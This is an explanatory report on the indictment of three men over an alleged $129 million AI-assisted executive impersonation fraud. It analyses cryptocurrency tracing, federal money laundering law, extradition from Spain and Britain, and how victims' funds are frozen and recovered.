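A subpoena is a legal order to hand over records. Prosecutors can get one fairly easily because, unlike a search warrant, it doesn't require probable cause. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a bitcoin user had no constitutional right to privacy in an exchange's records of his transactions, so investigators did not need a warrant for them.

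American subpoenas have limited force abroad, so investigators normally send a mutual legal assistance request, in which one government formally asks another to collect evidence. The answer can take months. American law lets the Justice Department subpoena a foreign bank without such a request if the bank keeps an account at a bank in the United States, as the Lisbon bank does in this example. Financial intelligence units can also exchange information quickly, and FinCEN has a programme for doing so with its foreign counterparts. This information can show investigators where to look, but they usually still need a formal request to get records they can use in court.

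The first two steps are straightforward to trace once the Lisbon bank's records arrive, as in an ordinary bank investigation. The records list the wire from Ohio and the three payments out, with the recipients' names and account numbers.

The exchange's records then link the $1 million to a wallet, because they show both the incoming bank payment and the address that received the coins. The broker's records should do the same if the broker kept them properly. Investigators can check both sets of records against the blockchain, which should show transfers of 998,000 and 990,000 coins to the stated addresses at the stated times.

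The dealer's $1 million is harder to trace. His bank records show the money arriving, and the blockchain shows stablecoins leaving wallets, but neither record links the two. Even if investigators know which wallets are his, they may not be able to tell which transfer the $1 million paid for. If he sent six transfers of between 950,000 and 1,000,000 coins that day, any of them could be the right one because he doesn't publish his fee, and a good defence lawyer would point this out.

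Tracing where the coins went next could help investigators identify the right transfer. Suppose the coins from the exchange and the broker both move to a single address two days later, and one of the dealer's six transfers goes there too. That transfer is now by far the best candidate. A message on the dealer's phone in which the customer gives him the address would be even better evidence, because it would link the bank payment to the wallet without the need to match amounts.

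The link between a bank account and a wallet is often the hardest to prove because the full conversion may appear only in the seller's records, and some sellers keep none. By contrast, a transfer between two banks appears in the records of both, and a transfer between two wallets appears on the blockchain.

The company that issues the stablecoin can see every transfer of its coin on the blockchain, but it normally knows the identities of only the customers who buy from it directly, mostly exchanges and other large businesses. The dealer probably got his coins from somebody else, so the issuer would be unable to tell investigators who the dealer's customer was.

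Finally, investigators have to show who controls the address where the coins end up. The company in Lisbon may have a straw director, and the exchange account may be in a mule's name. Finding the address's private key on a seized device would be strong evidence, as would a later transfer to an exchange account that the suspect can be shown to use.

### Whether cryptocurrency makes money untraceable

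Cryptocurrency can sometimes be traced, so the common claim that it is untraceable is false as a general statement, though partly true. Professional tracers tend to say that a public ledger makes money easier to follow than bank records do, which is also partly true.

Cryptocurrency is easiest to trace when it moves between wallets on one blockchain. An analyst can list every transfer through nine wallets in minutes without asking anyone for records, whereas following money through nine banks can take nine separate requests. The ledger is also permanent, while banks eventually destroy old records, so investigators can still use a wallet's history if someone connects it to a name years later.

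However, the ledger contains no names. If a wallet's owner never uses a business that checks identities and never makes a mistake such as logging in from home, investigators may be able to trace every transfer without learning who owns the money.

Published cases probably make tracing look more effective than it is. Prosecutors announce the cases in which they identified someone, but rarely those in which tracing stopped at an unregistered broker. Nobody has a reliable count of the failures, so the success rate is unknown.

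Converting bank money into cryptocurrency seems to give a launderer a chance to break the trail at the point of conversion, but later transactions are recorded publicly. How much the conversion hides depends heavily on who sells the cryptocurrency. Buying from a regulated exchange under one's own name would hide very little.

In the Manhattan case, prosecutors allege that the three men and others received a share. Prosecutors could not have learned those names from a public ledger alone, so they must have had another source, such as exchange records, seized devices, messages or a cooperating witness. They have not disclosed which. The release quotes Hazan's alleged boast word for word, so investigators probably have at least some messages, a recording or someone who heard him.

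## June to November 2026: the arrests, the laundering charges and extradition

According to the Justice Department release, Spanish authorities arrested Soall on June 17, 2026, and Hazan on August 5, and British authorities arrested Sheetrit on September 7. ABC News gives the same month for each arrest. The Jerusalem Post gives July 17 for Soall and September 7 for Hazan. These look like mistakes, because the first is exactly one month late and the second is the date of Sheetrit's arrest.

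The court kept the indictment sealed until November 5, about two months after the last arrest. Courts often seal indictments while suspects are at large, because someone who learns of the charges can flee to a country that won't extradite him. It is unclear when the grand jury approved the indictment, so the first arrests may have come before it.

### The alleged roles

Soall allegedly played the lawyers, while Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly laundered the proceeds. Greig reports that Hazan was in charge of the laundering, and prosecutors quote his alleged words. Published reports contain little about Sheetrit beyond the general claim that he took part in the laundering and other activities, and do not connect him to any particular account, purchase or message.

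Each man nevertheless faces all seven counts. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a member of a conspiracy can be guilty of crimes other members commit to further it, if those crimes were reasonably foreseeable. A jury could therefore convict Soall of laundering even if he never handled the money, or Hazan of identity theft even if he never spoke to an employee.

Prosecutors also list aliases, including "Seba Clarke" and "Rocky Balboa" for Soall and "Superman Cash" and "Impossible Mission" for Hazan, but none for Sheetrit. If the evidence includes messages sent under these names, prosecutors will have to prove who wrote them, much as they would have to prove who controls a cryptocurrency wallet.

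### Hazan's alleged boasts and his 2008 conviction

Hazan allegedly boasted that he had been laundering money since 1994, had laundered more than $400 million in three years, and was "number one all over the world" among professional launderers. Edelson attributes these statements to the indictment, and according to Bot Mutiny they also appear in the release.

Nobody has published an account, a list of clients or a set of transactions to support the $400 million figure. Even a sincere estimate would be ambiguous, because someone who moves the same $10 million through four accounts might count it as $10 million or $40 million.

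Adding the $400 million to the $129 million could count some of the money twice. Prosecutors have not disclosed when Hazan allegedly made the boast, so those three years could include much of the alleged scheme, and some of the $129 million might already be in the $400 million.

The boast could still be used at trial to show what Hazan knew. The laundering charges require proof that he knew the money came from crime, and a man who advertises himself as a professional launderer would find it hard to claim he thought he was processing ordinary payments. His lawyers could answer that he was showing off. Federal evidence rules would also allow the jury to consider the boast against Soall and Sheetrit if Hazan made it to further a conspiracy they had joined, for example to win a client's business, but generally not if he was just chatting.

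Prosecutors can't use Hazan's 2008 Manhattan conviction for bank fraud conspiracy to argue that he is prone to fraud. A judge may admit it for a narrower purpose, such as proving knowledge, but the earlier bank fraud probably has little to do with whether he understood a cryptocurrency purchase in 2025.

### The seven counts

Bot Mutiny lists the charges and the maximum sentence for each.

| Charge | Counts | Maximum per count |
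|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 1 | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | 1 | 20 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | 2 | 2 years |
| Money laundering conspiracy | 1 | 20 years |
| Money laundering | 2 | 20 years |

Smith (2026), in *Three Charged in $129 Million AI CEO Impersonation Scheme*, an article on the blog Legal Insurrection, also reports seven counts with these maximums. The maximums add up to 104 years, the figure Greig gives. That total is a poor guide to the likely sentence because federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which depend heavily on the size of the loss, and often let sentences for related crimes run at the same time.

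Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through lies about important facts, using an electronic communication that crosses a state or national border. The maximum sentence rises to 30 years in prison if the fraud affects a financial institution. One of the alleged victims is a bank, but the stated maximum in this case is 20 years, so prosecutors apparently have not charged the more serious form.

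Aggravated identity theft means using a real person's identity during certain other crimes, including wire fraud. The two-year sentence is fixed, although news reports call it a maximum, and a judge must add it to any sentence for the fraud. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the offence to cases where the misuse of identity is at the heart of the crime. Impersonating a named chief executive to give orders seems to meet that test easily. For the impersonated lawyers, prosecutors would have to show that the names belonged to real people.

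### Which laundering law the charges probably use

Published accounts of the indictment do not give section numbers for the three laundering counts, but the maximum sentences narrow the possibilities. The two main federal laundering offences are in sections 1956 and 1957 of Title 18 of the US Code. Section 1956 carries up to 20 years in prison and section 1957 up to 10. If the stated maximums are right, the two money laundering counts must fall under section 1956. Greig's total supports this, since it would be 84 years if those two counts carried 10 years each.

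A laundering conspiracy carries the same maximum sentence as the crime the conspirators agreed to commit. A 20-year maximum means the alleged agreement included a section 1956 offence, though it could also have included one under section 1957.

Section 1957 is in some ways easier to prove because it doesn't require that anyone tried to hide anything. It covers knowingly making a transaction of more than $10,000 in criminal property through a financial institution. But when the offence takes place abroad, it applies only to defendants with a specified tie to the United States, such as citizenship or residence. That makes it awkward to use against three foreigners arrested in Europe.

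Section 1956 contains several offences, and the wording of the allegations points to the one usually called concealment laundering. To convict, a jury would have to find that:

1. the defendant carried out or attempted a financial transaction;
2. the money really was the proceeds of a crime on a statutory list, which includes wire fraud;
3. the defendant knew that the money came from some kind of felony; and
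4. the defendant knew that the transaction was designed, at least in part, to hide the nature, location, source, ownership or control of the proceeds.

The third element does not require a launderer to know which felony produced the money. If Hazan believed the money came from drug dealing, he could still be guilty of laundering the proceeds of wire fraud.

The money laundering statute can apply to cryptocurrency transactions. In 2014, a Manhattan federal judge held that people can launder money with bitcoin, rejecting the argument of Silk Road founder Ross Ulbricht that the statute did not cover it. In this case, the money allegedly began in bank accounts, so the cryptocurrency purchases would also involve ordinary funds.

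A separate part of section 1956 covers international transfers. It applies to anyone who sends money into or out of the United States to hide criminal proceeds or to promote a listed crime, which means to help carry it out. The knowledge requirements for hiding proceeds are much the same as for concealment laundering. For promotion, the statute doesn't require that the money be proceeds.

### When a victim's wire becomes proceeds

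In a fraud of this kind, it isn't obvious when the stolen money becomes "proceeds". When the employee of the invented Ohio manufacturer wires $3 million to Lisbon, the conspirators have nothing to launder while the payment is on its way, because the wire is how they get the money. If that wire also counted as laundering the proceeds, almost every successful wire fraud would automatically be money laundering too.

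The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, considered a similar sequence in *United States v. Johnson* (1992). Investors had wired money to a fraudster's account, and prosecutors charged him with laundering under section 1957 for the incoming wires. The court overturned those convictions because he did not have the money until the wires arrived.

*United States v. Piervinanzi* (1994) matters more in Manhattan, because it is a Second Circuit decision and binds the trial court there. The defendants had tried to steal money from banks by wiring it overseas. The Second Circuit overturned a section 1957 conviction for much the same reason as in *Johnson*. But it upheld convictions under section 1956 for international transfers, because sending the money abroad promoted the bank fraud and the promotion offence does not require the money to be the proceeds of a crime.

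Under these rulings, the wire to Lisbon in the Ohio example could support a charge of international promotion, but not of concealing proceeds. Once the Lisbon bank has credited the account, the $3 million is proceeds. If the account holder then buys cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from, that purchase is a new transaction and can be concealment laundering.

The alleged order of events in the Manhattan case therefore helps prosecutors, because the conversion came after the money arrived. The argument that the laundering was the same conduct as the fraud would be stronger if a charge rested only on a victim's wire. It is also stronger for the final distribution to the three men, since most group frauds involve dividing the money. To rely on those payments, prosecutors would need evidence that they were themselves designed to hide something.

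Defendants could once also argue that paying a scheme's expenses was not laundering. In *United States v. Santos* (2008), a divided Supreme Court held that "proceeds" meant profits in a case about an illegal lottery, so paying the winners was not laundering. Congress changed the definition in 2009 to include gross receipts. The full $3 million would now count as proceeds, even if the conspirators had spent $500,000 on accounts and equipment.

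### Whether the purpose was to conceal

The Supreme Court decided *Cuellar v. United States* on the same day as *Santos*. Police in Texas had stopped Humberto Cuellar as he drove towards Mexico with nearly $81,000 in a secret compartment under the floor of his car. Someone had spread animal hair around it, apparently to mask the smell of drugs. Prosecutors charged him with transporting money abroad to conceal it.

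All nine justices agreed that the evidence was insufficient. Cuellar had hidden the cash, but the statute requires that the transport be designed to hide something about the money, such as who owned it. The evidence suggested that the trip's purpose was to pay the leaders of a drug operation in Mexico. The Court distinguished how someone moves money from why they move it. It also rejected Cuellar's broader argument that laundering must make the money look legitimate.

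The Second Circuit applied *Cuellar* in *United States v. Ness* (2009). Ness's armoured-car business had carried millions of dollars in drug money, and he had avoided keeping records and used coded language. The court overturned his laundering convictions because this secrecy proved only that he had hidden the transport, not that the money was moved in order to conceal its ownership or source.

The defence has a real argument about cryptocurrency under *Cuellar*. A thief who wants to pay three partners in different countries might choose it only because it is quick to send across borders and easy to divide.

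The words "in whole or in part" mean that prosecutors needn't prove concealment was the only purpose. They could try to show that it was one purpose by pointing to a straw buyer, a series of transfers that made no commercial sense, or messages about keeping the police from finding the money. If Hazan sold his services as a launderer, clients were presumably paying for concealment as well as speed. The published allegations include this purpose but almost none of the evidence for it, so it is hard to judge whether prosecutors could prove it.

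### Conspiracy without an overt act

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Under the general federal conspiracy law, prosecutors must also prove an overt act, which is a step by a member to carry out the plan, such as opening a bank account. In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously held that they need not prove one for a laundering conspiracy, because Congress had written the requirement into the general law but left it out of section 1956.

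Prosecutors still have to prove that two or more people agreed to launder money and that the defendant knowingly joined them. Agreeing to help with a fraud is not enough. If Soall only posed as lawyers and did not know what happened to the money, he would have a defence to the laundering conspiracy charge. The allegation that he received a share of the cryptocurrency suggests he knew something about the conversion, although he could have accepted payment without agreeing on how others would disguise the money.

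*Whitfield* probably helps prosecutors most when they can show an agreement from a defendant's messages but cannot trace the defendant's own transactions. Prosecutors can also charge laundering conspiracy without any other offense. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged in Money Laundering Conspiracy Using New Hampshire Business* (2026) describes the indictment of three men on a single count of conspiracy to launder the proceeds of business email frauds.

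Acts still affect where the case can be brought, because prosecutors can generally bring a laundering conspiracy case in any district where a conspirator acted to further it. None of the six companies with itemised losses is in New York, but the stopped payment of October 2024 involved a New York investment firm, and dollar wires to foreign accounts often pass through banks in Manhattan. Either could connect the case to the district, though published accounts do not identify the acts prosecutors rely on.

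### Foreigners acting abroad

Under section 1956(f), American laundering law applies to a foreigner's conduct abroad only if the conduct "occurs in part in the United States" and the transaction, or series of related transactions, exceeds $10,000. Every itemised loss in this case is far above that amount, so any dispute over these conditions would be about whether part of the conduct occurred in the United States.

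The transactions in the US receiving accounts are the easiest for prosecutors, because buying cryptocurrency with money from a US bank account is conduct at least partly in the United States, even if the person giving the instructions is in Spain.

Wires that pass through American correspondent banks are the next easiest. In *United States v. Ho* (2020), Patrick Ho, a Hong Kong businessman, sent a bribe from Hong Kong to Uganda through banks in New York. He argued that the money had only passed through the United States, not gone to or from it. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld his convictions under the international transfer provision. In *United States v. Prevezon Holdings* (2017), a forfeiture case, a Manhattan trial judge likewise treated foreign parties' use of American correspondent banks as conduct in the United States.

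Laundering charges are harder to apply when money is converted after it is already abroad. If the account holder in Lisbon changes the $3 million into euros and buys stablecoins from a broker in Spain, the money is by then clearly proceeds, but the purchase may involve nobody in the United States and no American bank. Although the wire from Ohio clearly involves the United States, under *Piervinanzi* it is not yet a transaction in proceeds.

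Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging the wire as international promotion, relying on purchases made from American accounts, or arguing that the wire and the purchase were parts of a single course of conduct that began in Ohio. The last argument is the most open to challenge, because the statute requires part of the prohibited conduct itself, not just the earlier fraud, to occur in the United States.

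The British company's alleged loss of $11.6 million is most likely to raise this issue. If the company paid in pounds or euros to an account in Europe, the money may never have passed through an American bank. That could prevent a separate laundering count based on the payment, but it would not defeat the conspiracy charge, which needs only an agreement that included laundering with a sufficient American connection.

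### Extradition from Spain and the United Kingdom

Spain and the United Kingdom have to extradite the men before a New York jury can consider the case. Extradition is the formal transfer of a suspect or convicted person from one country to another, usually under a treaty. The courts that hear extradition requests do not decide whether the person is guilty.

Britain and Spain generally require dual criminality for extradition, meaning that the alleged conduct would also be a crime under their own law. The names of the offences don't have to match. In *Norris v. Government of the United States of America* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, told judges to compare the conduct and not the technical elements of the foreign charge. Fraud and money laundering are serious crimes in both countries, so the defendants are unlikely to have a strong dual criminality argument against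 extradition on the main charges. Aggravated identity theft has no exact equivalent in either country, but the impersonation was allegedly the means of the fraud.

If a country extradites someone on only some of the charges, the United States generally cannot try that person on the others. This rule, called the rule of specialty, gives a defendant a reason to contest individual charges even when he expects to lose on the rest.

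In Spain, an investigating judge of the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid, first decides whether to detain the suspect. After the formal extradition request arrives, the government decides whether to send the case to court. Judges of the Audiencia Nacional then hear the objections, and the losing side can ask the court's full criminal chamber to review the ruling. A refusal by the judges is final. The government can still decline to surrender the person after the judges approve extradition, but it rarely does.

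Soall may have an additional argument against extradition. The Jerusalem Post describes him as a dual Spanish and British national, and Greig as Spanish. The 1970 extradition treaty between Spain and the United States lets each government decide whether to hand over its own citizens. If Soall is a Spanish citizen, Spain could refuse to extradite him on that ground, which would not apply to Hazan, an Israeli.

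In the United Kingdom, extradition similarly involves both judges and ministers. A judge at Westminster Magistrates' Court in London checks the request and considers objections, including human rights, poor health and the "forum bar", which can stop an extradition when much of the alleged conduct took place in Britain. The United States does not have to present enough evidence for a conviction. If the judge finds no obstacle, the Home Secretary must order extradition unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. The suspect can then seek permission to appeal to the High Court.

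The forum bar helped Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government computers, defeat an extradition request in 2018. Sheetrit would probably find it harder to use, because he reportedly lives elsewhere and prosecutors have not publicly described anything he did in Britain.

Contested extraditions are slow. Spain arrested Joseph O'Connor, a British man wanted over the 2020 Twitter hack and a cryptocurrency theft, in July 2021, and he reached New York 21 months later, in April 2023. On the same timeline, Soall would reach New York in March 2028 and Hazan in May 2028. Spain has also extradited an Algerian man accused of selling fraud tools for bitcoin (SC Media, *Algerian man extradited from Spain, charged with running cybercrime operation*, 2026).

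A British case suggests a similar timescale. Reuters' *Cryptocurrency chief facing extradition from UK to US on fraud charges* (2026) describes the case of Manpreet Kohli, whom police arrested in London in 2024. He argued that American custody could not adequately protect him from suicide. The judge rejected this on August 19, 2026, at least 19 months after the arrest, and sent the case to ministers, with an appeal still possible. These examples are too few to give a reliable average, and a suspect who consents can be extradited within weeks or months. But if all three men fight extradition, a joint trial before 2028 looks unlikely.

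Suspects may spend this time in prison or at home. Kohli was free on £200,000 bail. According to laSexta's *La Audiencia Nacional mantiene en prisión al filántropo Chambers Jr* (2026), the Spanish court kept a philanthropist in prison because he might flee. Police had arrested him in Ibiza on July 10, and the United States accuses him of money laundering, which he denies. It is unclear whether Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit are in custody or on bail.

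On November 5, the Justice Department said all three extradition requests were pending. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* places one of the proceedings in London, which must be Sheetrit's because he is the only one British authorities arrested. As of early December, no public report described a ruling on any of the requests or a transfer to New York.

The defence has said almost nothing in public, apart from the unsourced denial that Heaton attributes to Sheetrit's lawyers. Defendants normally enter a plea when they first appear before the American court, so none of the three is likely to enter one until extradition is over.

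## Recovery of the money, from the first hours to December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported that authorities had seized, frozen or returned any of the $129 million. Bot Mutiny notes that prosecutors did not mention recovery in the release, and neither Greig nor ABC News reports any. The New York investment firm stopped the $2.85 million payment that Edelson describes before the money left, so it does not count as recovered.

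This silence is only weak evidence that the money is gone. A bank that returned a wire in 2025 would have had no reason to announce it, and prosecutors often get seizure warrants under seal. It is also unclear whether $129 million is what the companies sent or what they lost after any refunds. If it is what they sent, some companies may already have part of their money back.

Federal indictments for fraud and laundering usually end with a forfeiture allegation, a notice that the government will take property if the defendant is convicted. In *United States v. Michel*, an unrelated case, prosecutors gave notice that they would seek property traceable to the crimes, a money judgment and, if necessary, substitute property. Published accounts of the Manhattan indictment do not describe such a notice. If the indictment includes one, the public could learn from it what prosecutors want to take,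 but not what they have found.

### Recalls in the first hours

Suppose the invented Ohio manufacturer discovers the morning after its $3 million wire to Lisbon that the deal was fake. The company calls its bank, which sends a recall message asking the Lisbon bank to return the money. Before taking the money from its own customer, the Lisbon bank may ask the Ohio bank for a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover the Lisbon bank's losses if the recall turns out to be unjustified. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims to request the recall and the letter together.

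The manufacturer has few legal rights at this point. According to *Strategies For Wire Fraud Prevention As Risk Is On The Rise*, a law firm's article in Law360, senders have more rights to reverse automated clearing house transfers, the batch payments that American companies use for payroll and bills, than to reverse wires. A wire recall can still work a week later if the money is there and the receiving bank cooperates, so the article's usual limit of 24 hours is better read as a rule of thumb about how fast fraudsters empty accounts.

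Banks don't always respond to victims who contact them directly. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), home buyers wired more than $449,000 in August 2025 to a fraudster who had impersonated their lawyers by email. They reported the fraud to their own bank, but their real lawyers could not get an answer from the receiving bank. After the buyers filed a complaint with the FBI, the receiving bank responded to a request from the FBI and said that the full amount was still in the account and on hold. The report doesn't say whether the request caused the hold or only got the bank to disclose it.

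### The FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain

The FBI calls its procedure for freezing money stolen by wire transfer the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The Recovery Asset Team runs it from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, which takes reports of online fraud from the public.

If the receiving account is in the United States, the team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If it learns that the money has moved on, it can also ask for a freeze on the next account, which the FBI calls the "second hop". If the receiving account is abroad, the team passes the complaint to FinCEN, the FBI office responsible for that country and a field office in the United States, as described in the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*.

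The conditions have changed. ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), a notice from the trade association of American title insurers, lists four: the wire had to be international, it had to be for at least $50,000, the bank had to have sent a recall, and no more than 72 hours could have passed. The procedure now covers domestic payments as well. The FBI still requires international complaints to meet "established thresholds", but its description of the process does not give them. FinCEN (2026) treats 72 hours as the period in which success is most likely, not as a cut-off.

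Every itemised loss in the Manhattan case is far above the old $50,000 minimum. The time limit would have been harder to meet, because the impostors allegedly demanded secrecy.

The FBI's figures for 2025 show how much the team froze. The international losses and percentage below come from subtracting the domestic figures from the totals.

| Kill Chain cases, 2025 | Incidents | Reported losses | Frozen | Share frozen |
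|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $832,965,941 | $507,042,623 | 61% |
| International | 326 | $330,953,905 | $171,970,560 | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,163,919,846 | $679,013,183 | 58% |

The gap between domestic and international cases is smaller than one might expect, since a foreign freeze needs many more institutions to cooperate. The average international case was also larger, at about $1 million compared with $233,000 for domestic cases.

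The 52% figure covers only complaints the team selected, so it is not a company's chance of freezing a wire it sent abroad. In 2025, IC3 received 24,768 complaints about business email fraud alone, and the team started only 3,900 Kill Chain cases for all kinds of fraud. The team chooses complaints that are complete and meet its thresholds, and these probably include a disproportionate number that victims reported quickly. A company that discovered its loss after three weeks may not appear in the table.

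The 61% figure measures money frozen, not money returned to victims, although the FBI calls it a "recovery rate" in its description of the domestic process. The bank or a court still has to decide who owns the frozen money, and several victims may have paid into the same account.

### Freezes in other countries

FinCEN sends the details to Portugal's financial intelligence unit and encourages the unit to stop the money and send it back, because FinCEN cannot give orders to a bank in Lisbon. Portuguese law determines whether that is possible and for how long.

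FinCEN has run this programme since 2015 and has dealt with 96 foreign jurisdictions. By April 2026, it had helped stop $1.8 billion and return more than $1 billion to 5,790 American victims. From January 20, 2025, to April 2026, it helped stop $268.2 million and return $157.3 million, about 59% of the amount stopped. Business email fraud accounted for $120.5 million of the money stopped in that period.

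Multiplying 59% by the 52% of international losses that the Kill Chain froze gives about 31 cents returned for each dollar lost in a reported case. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures overlap and cover different periods, and some of the frozen money may still be returned. It is probably closer to what a victim should expect than the FBI's 58%, but it applies only to cases the authorities accepted.

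FinCEN's programme serves American victims. The British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million would more likely have gone to its own bank and the British police, who could have used INTERPOL's Global Rapid Intervention of Payments, or I-GRIP. It lets police in the victim's country send an urgent request to police in the country that received the money. INTERPOL passes on the request but has no power to freeze an account, so the receiving country's authorities have to act under their own law.

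Those laws differ in how much an agency can do before it needs a judge. A 2024 European Union directive on money laundering requires each member state to let its financial intelligence unit suspend the use of an account for up to five working days. Five of the nine countries in the Manhattan case, including Spain, are member states and generally have until July 2027 to comply, well over a year after the last alleged payment.

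A freeze of five working days would give investigators time to ask a judge for a longer one, though it would be too short to settle who owns the money. The bank would also not have to choose between its customer and a foreign victim based on a recall message.

Someone also has to notice an account before it can be suspended. The *Activity Report 2025* (2026) of SEPBLAC, Spain's financial intelligence unit, says the unit's system for reporting mule accounts was improved because cyber fraud is frequent and increasingly linked to organised crime. A report on a mule account may come too late to help the first victim but still protect later ones.

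### Cases in which the money came back

In one case from the FBI's annual report, a victim's complaint helped protect another victim. In March 2025, an older victim in Missouri who was buying a property wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account in the United States. The Recovery Asset Team had the account frozen. Its owner was also a fraud victim and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank contacted the Oregon bank to check the payment, and the Oregon bank recalled it.

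The Oregon payment went to an account that already had a fraud warning on it. If the alleged conspirators in the Manhattan case used each account for only one victim, a warning about one account would not have protected the next company. Prosecutors have not disclosed whether any victims shared an account.

Authorities recovered a much larger sum in 2024. A commodity company in Singapore received an email that seemed to come from a supplier and asked for payment to a new account in Timor-Leste. The company sent $42.3 million on July 19 and discovered the fraud four days later, when the real supplier complained that it had not been paid. Singapore's police sent a request through I-GRIP, and by July 25 the authorities in Timor-Leste had found and withheld $39 million. They later arrested seven people and recovered more than $2 million in further funds, bringing the total to about 97% of the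 loss.

This recovery came six days after the payment, twice FinCEN's 72-hour window. It worked because most of the money was still in the receiving account. Perhaps the fraudsters had trouble moving $39 million out of a small country's banking system without attracting attention, but INTERPOL did not explain in its public statement why the money was still there.

A second Singapore case, from March 2025, resembles the Manhattan allegations more closely. A finance director joined a video call in which fraudsters used AI deepfakes to impersonate his company's executives. He then sent more than $499,000 to a company account in Singapore. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, he became suspicious and alerted the bank and the police. By then most of the money had moved to Hong Kong. The anti-fraud centres of the two cities' police forces already worked together, and within days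 they had frozen the full amount.

The fraudsters in this case moved the money faster than those in the 2024 case, but the victim also noticed sooner because the fraudsters asked for more. If they had settled for $499,000, the finance director might not have called anyone for days.

In both Singapore cases, the money was still in bank accounts when the police found it, but in the fraud against the Ohio restaurant chain, transfers had allegedly emptied the first account quickly. As with tracing, the published cases are probably the more successful ones, so the Singapore cases show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

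### After the money becomes cryptocurrency

Once the money has become cryptocurrency, freezing it depends on what kind of cryptocurrency it is and who holds it.

Some stablecoin issuers can freeze the coins at an address, cancel them, and create replacements for the authorities. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it in a private wallet. But if the bitcoin is in an account at an exchange, the exchange holds the keys and can block withdrawals.

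Issuers can freeze coins quickly, but the legal process that follows is slow. In November 2023, Tether froze about $225 million of the coins it had issued, in connection with investment fraud in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department filed a court action to take ownership of the money 19 months later, in June 2025. The last alleged payment in the Manhattan case was in February 2026. If an issuer froze coins that month, a similar action after the same delay would not be filed until September 2027.

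American investigators normally need a seizure warrant to take cryptocurrency rather than just block it. A judge issues the warrant on probable cause to believe that the property is subject to forfeiture. An exchange in the United States has to comply. The warrant also gives investigators the legal right to coins in a private wallet, but they need the wallet's key to move them. The arrests in Spain and the United Kingdom may have given police a chance to find keys on phones or computers, but no public report mentions a search.

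Prosecutors can seize cryptocurrency long before a trial. According to the Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds*, prosecutors in Brooklyn announced the indictment of the businessman Chen Zhi together with a forfeiture action against about $15 billion in bitcoin that was already in American custody. In the Soall case, Manhattan prosecutors announced no seizure with the indictment. Because prosecutors like to publicise large seizures, this is some evidence that they had not made one before November 5, but it is only weak evidence about smaller amounts.

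### Requests to nine legal systems

A New York seizure warrant has no direct force in Lisbon or Singapore. For money still in foreign accounts, the Justice Department normally sends a mutual legal assistance request, and a court or prosecutor in the other country decides whether to freeze the account. Eight of the nine countries with receiving accounts are foreign, so investigators may need at least eight sets of requests, plus more for exchanges or brokers in other countries.

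When investigators need records from several countries, the total delay depends on how many requests must wait for the answer to an earlier one. Suppose each request takes six months. If investigators know all the receiving accounts, they can send eight requests at once and have the answers in six months. But if the Portuguese bank's records lead to a broker in Spain, and the broker's records lead to an exchange in Singapore, the three requests take 18 months, which gives the owner of the coins plenty of time to move them.

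The eight countries also have different rules. One may require evidence that the money in the account came from the fraud, while another may allow a freeze on other property of the same value. A local account holder can usually challenge the order, and a creditor may claim the money too. A country that confiscates the money for the United States may want to keep a share, which the two governments then have to negotiate.

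Within the European Union, one member state's court order to freeze criminal property generally has effect in the others, and in urgent cases the receiving authority has to decide on it within 48 hours. If Spain opened its own criminal investigation, a Spanish order could reach accounts in Austria, Greece, Portugal and Slovakia faster than four separate American requests. The United States cannot issue such an order itself, and no public report describes a Spanish investigation of the money.

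The other shortcut is in American forfeiture law, which allows prosecutors to seize the equivalent amount from the Lisbon bank's account at a bank in New York, if it has one. The Lisbon bank can then deduct the loss from its customer's balance. This avoids a request to Portugal, but it works poorly once the customer has withdrawn the money, because the Lisbon bank can then contest the forfeiture as the owner of the seized funds. Prosecutors also use the power sparingly, since it puts pressure on a foreign bank that may have done nothing wrong and can annoy that bank's government.

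### Forfeiture and substitute assets

Forfeiture transfers property to the government. In a criminal case it follows a conviction, so extradition has to come first. A trial of all three men may not begin before 2028. For wire fraud, the government can take the proceeds and anything bought with them. For laundering, it can take any property "involved in" the offence, which courts have read to include legitimate money that someone mixed with criminal proceeds to disguise them.

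If the proceeds are gone, the court can enter a money judgment, an order to pay a stated amount. Prosecutors can then ask for substitute assets, which are other property of the defendant up to the same value. They first have to show that, because of something the defendant did, the original property:

- cannot be found with reasonable effort;
- has gone to someone else;
- is outside the court's reach;
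- has lost much of its value; or
- is mixed with other property and hard to separate.

Converting bank deposits into cryptocurrency and distributing it could easily meet several of these conditions. A house a defendant bought honestly in 2015 might then be at risk, although seizing a house abroad would again require that country's help.

Congress exempted launderers who only handled money for others and kept none of it from having to give up substitute assets, unless they carried out at least three transactions totalling $100,000 or more within a year. This exemption could in theory help Hazan or Sheetrit, but with losses in the millions, prosecutors could defeat it by linking either man to only a few purchases.

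The size of each man's money judgment is harder to predict. In *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a member of a drug conspiracy did not have to forfeit proceeds that only his co-conspirator had obtained. Courts have disagreed about how far this reasoning extends to fraud and laundering. If it applies here, Soall might have to forfeit only the money he obtained, even if a jury convicted him of the whole conspiracy.

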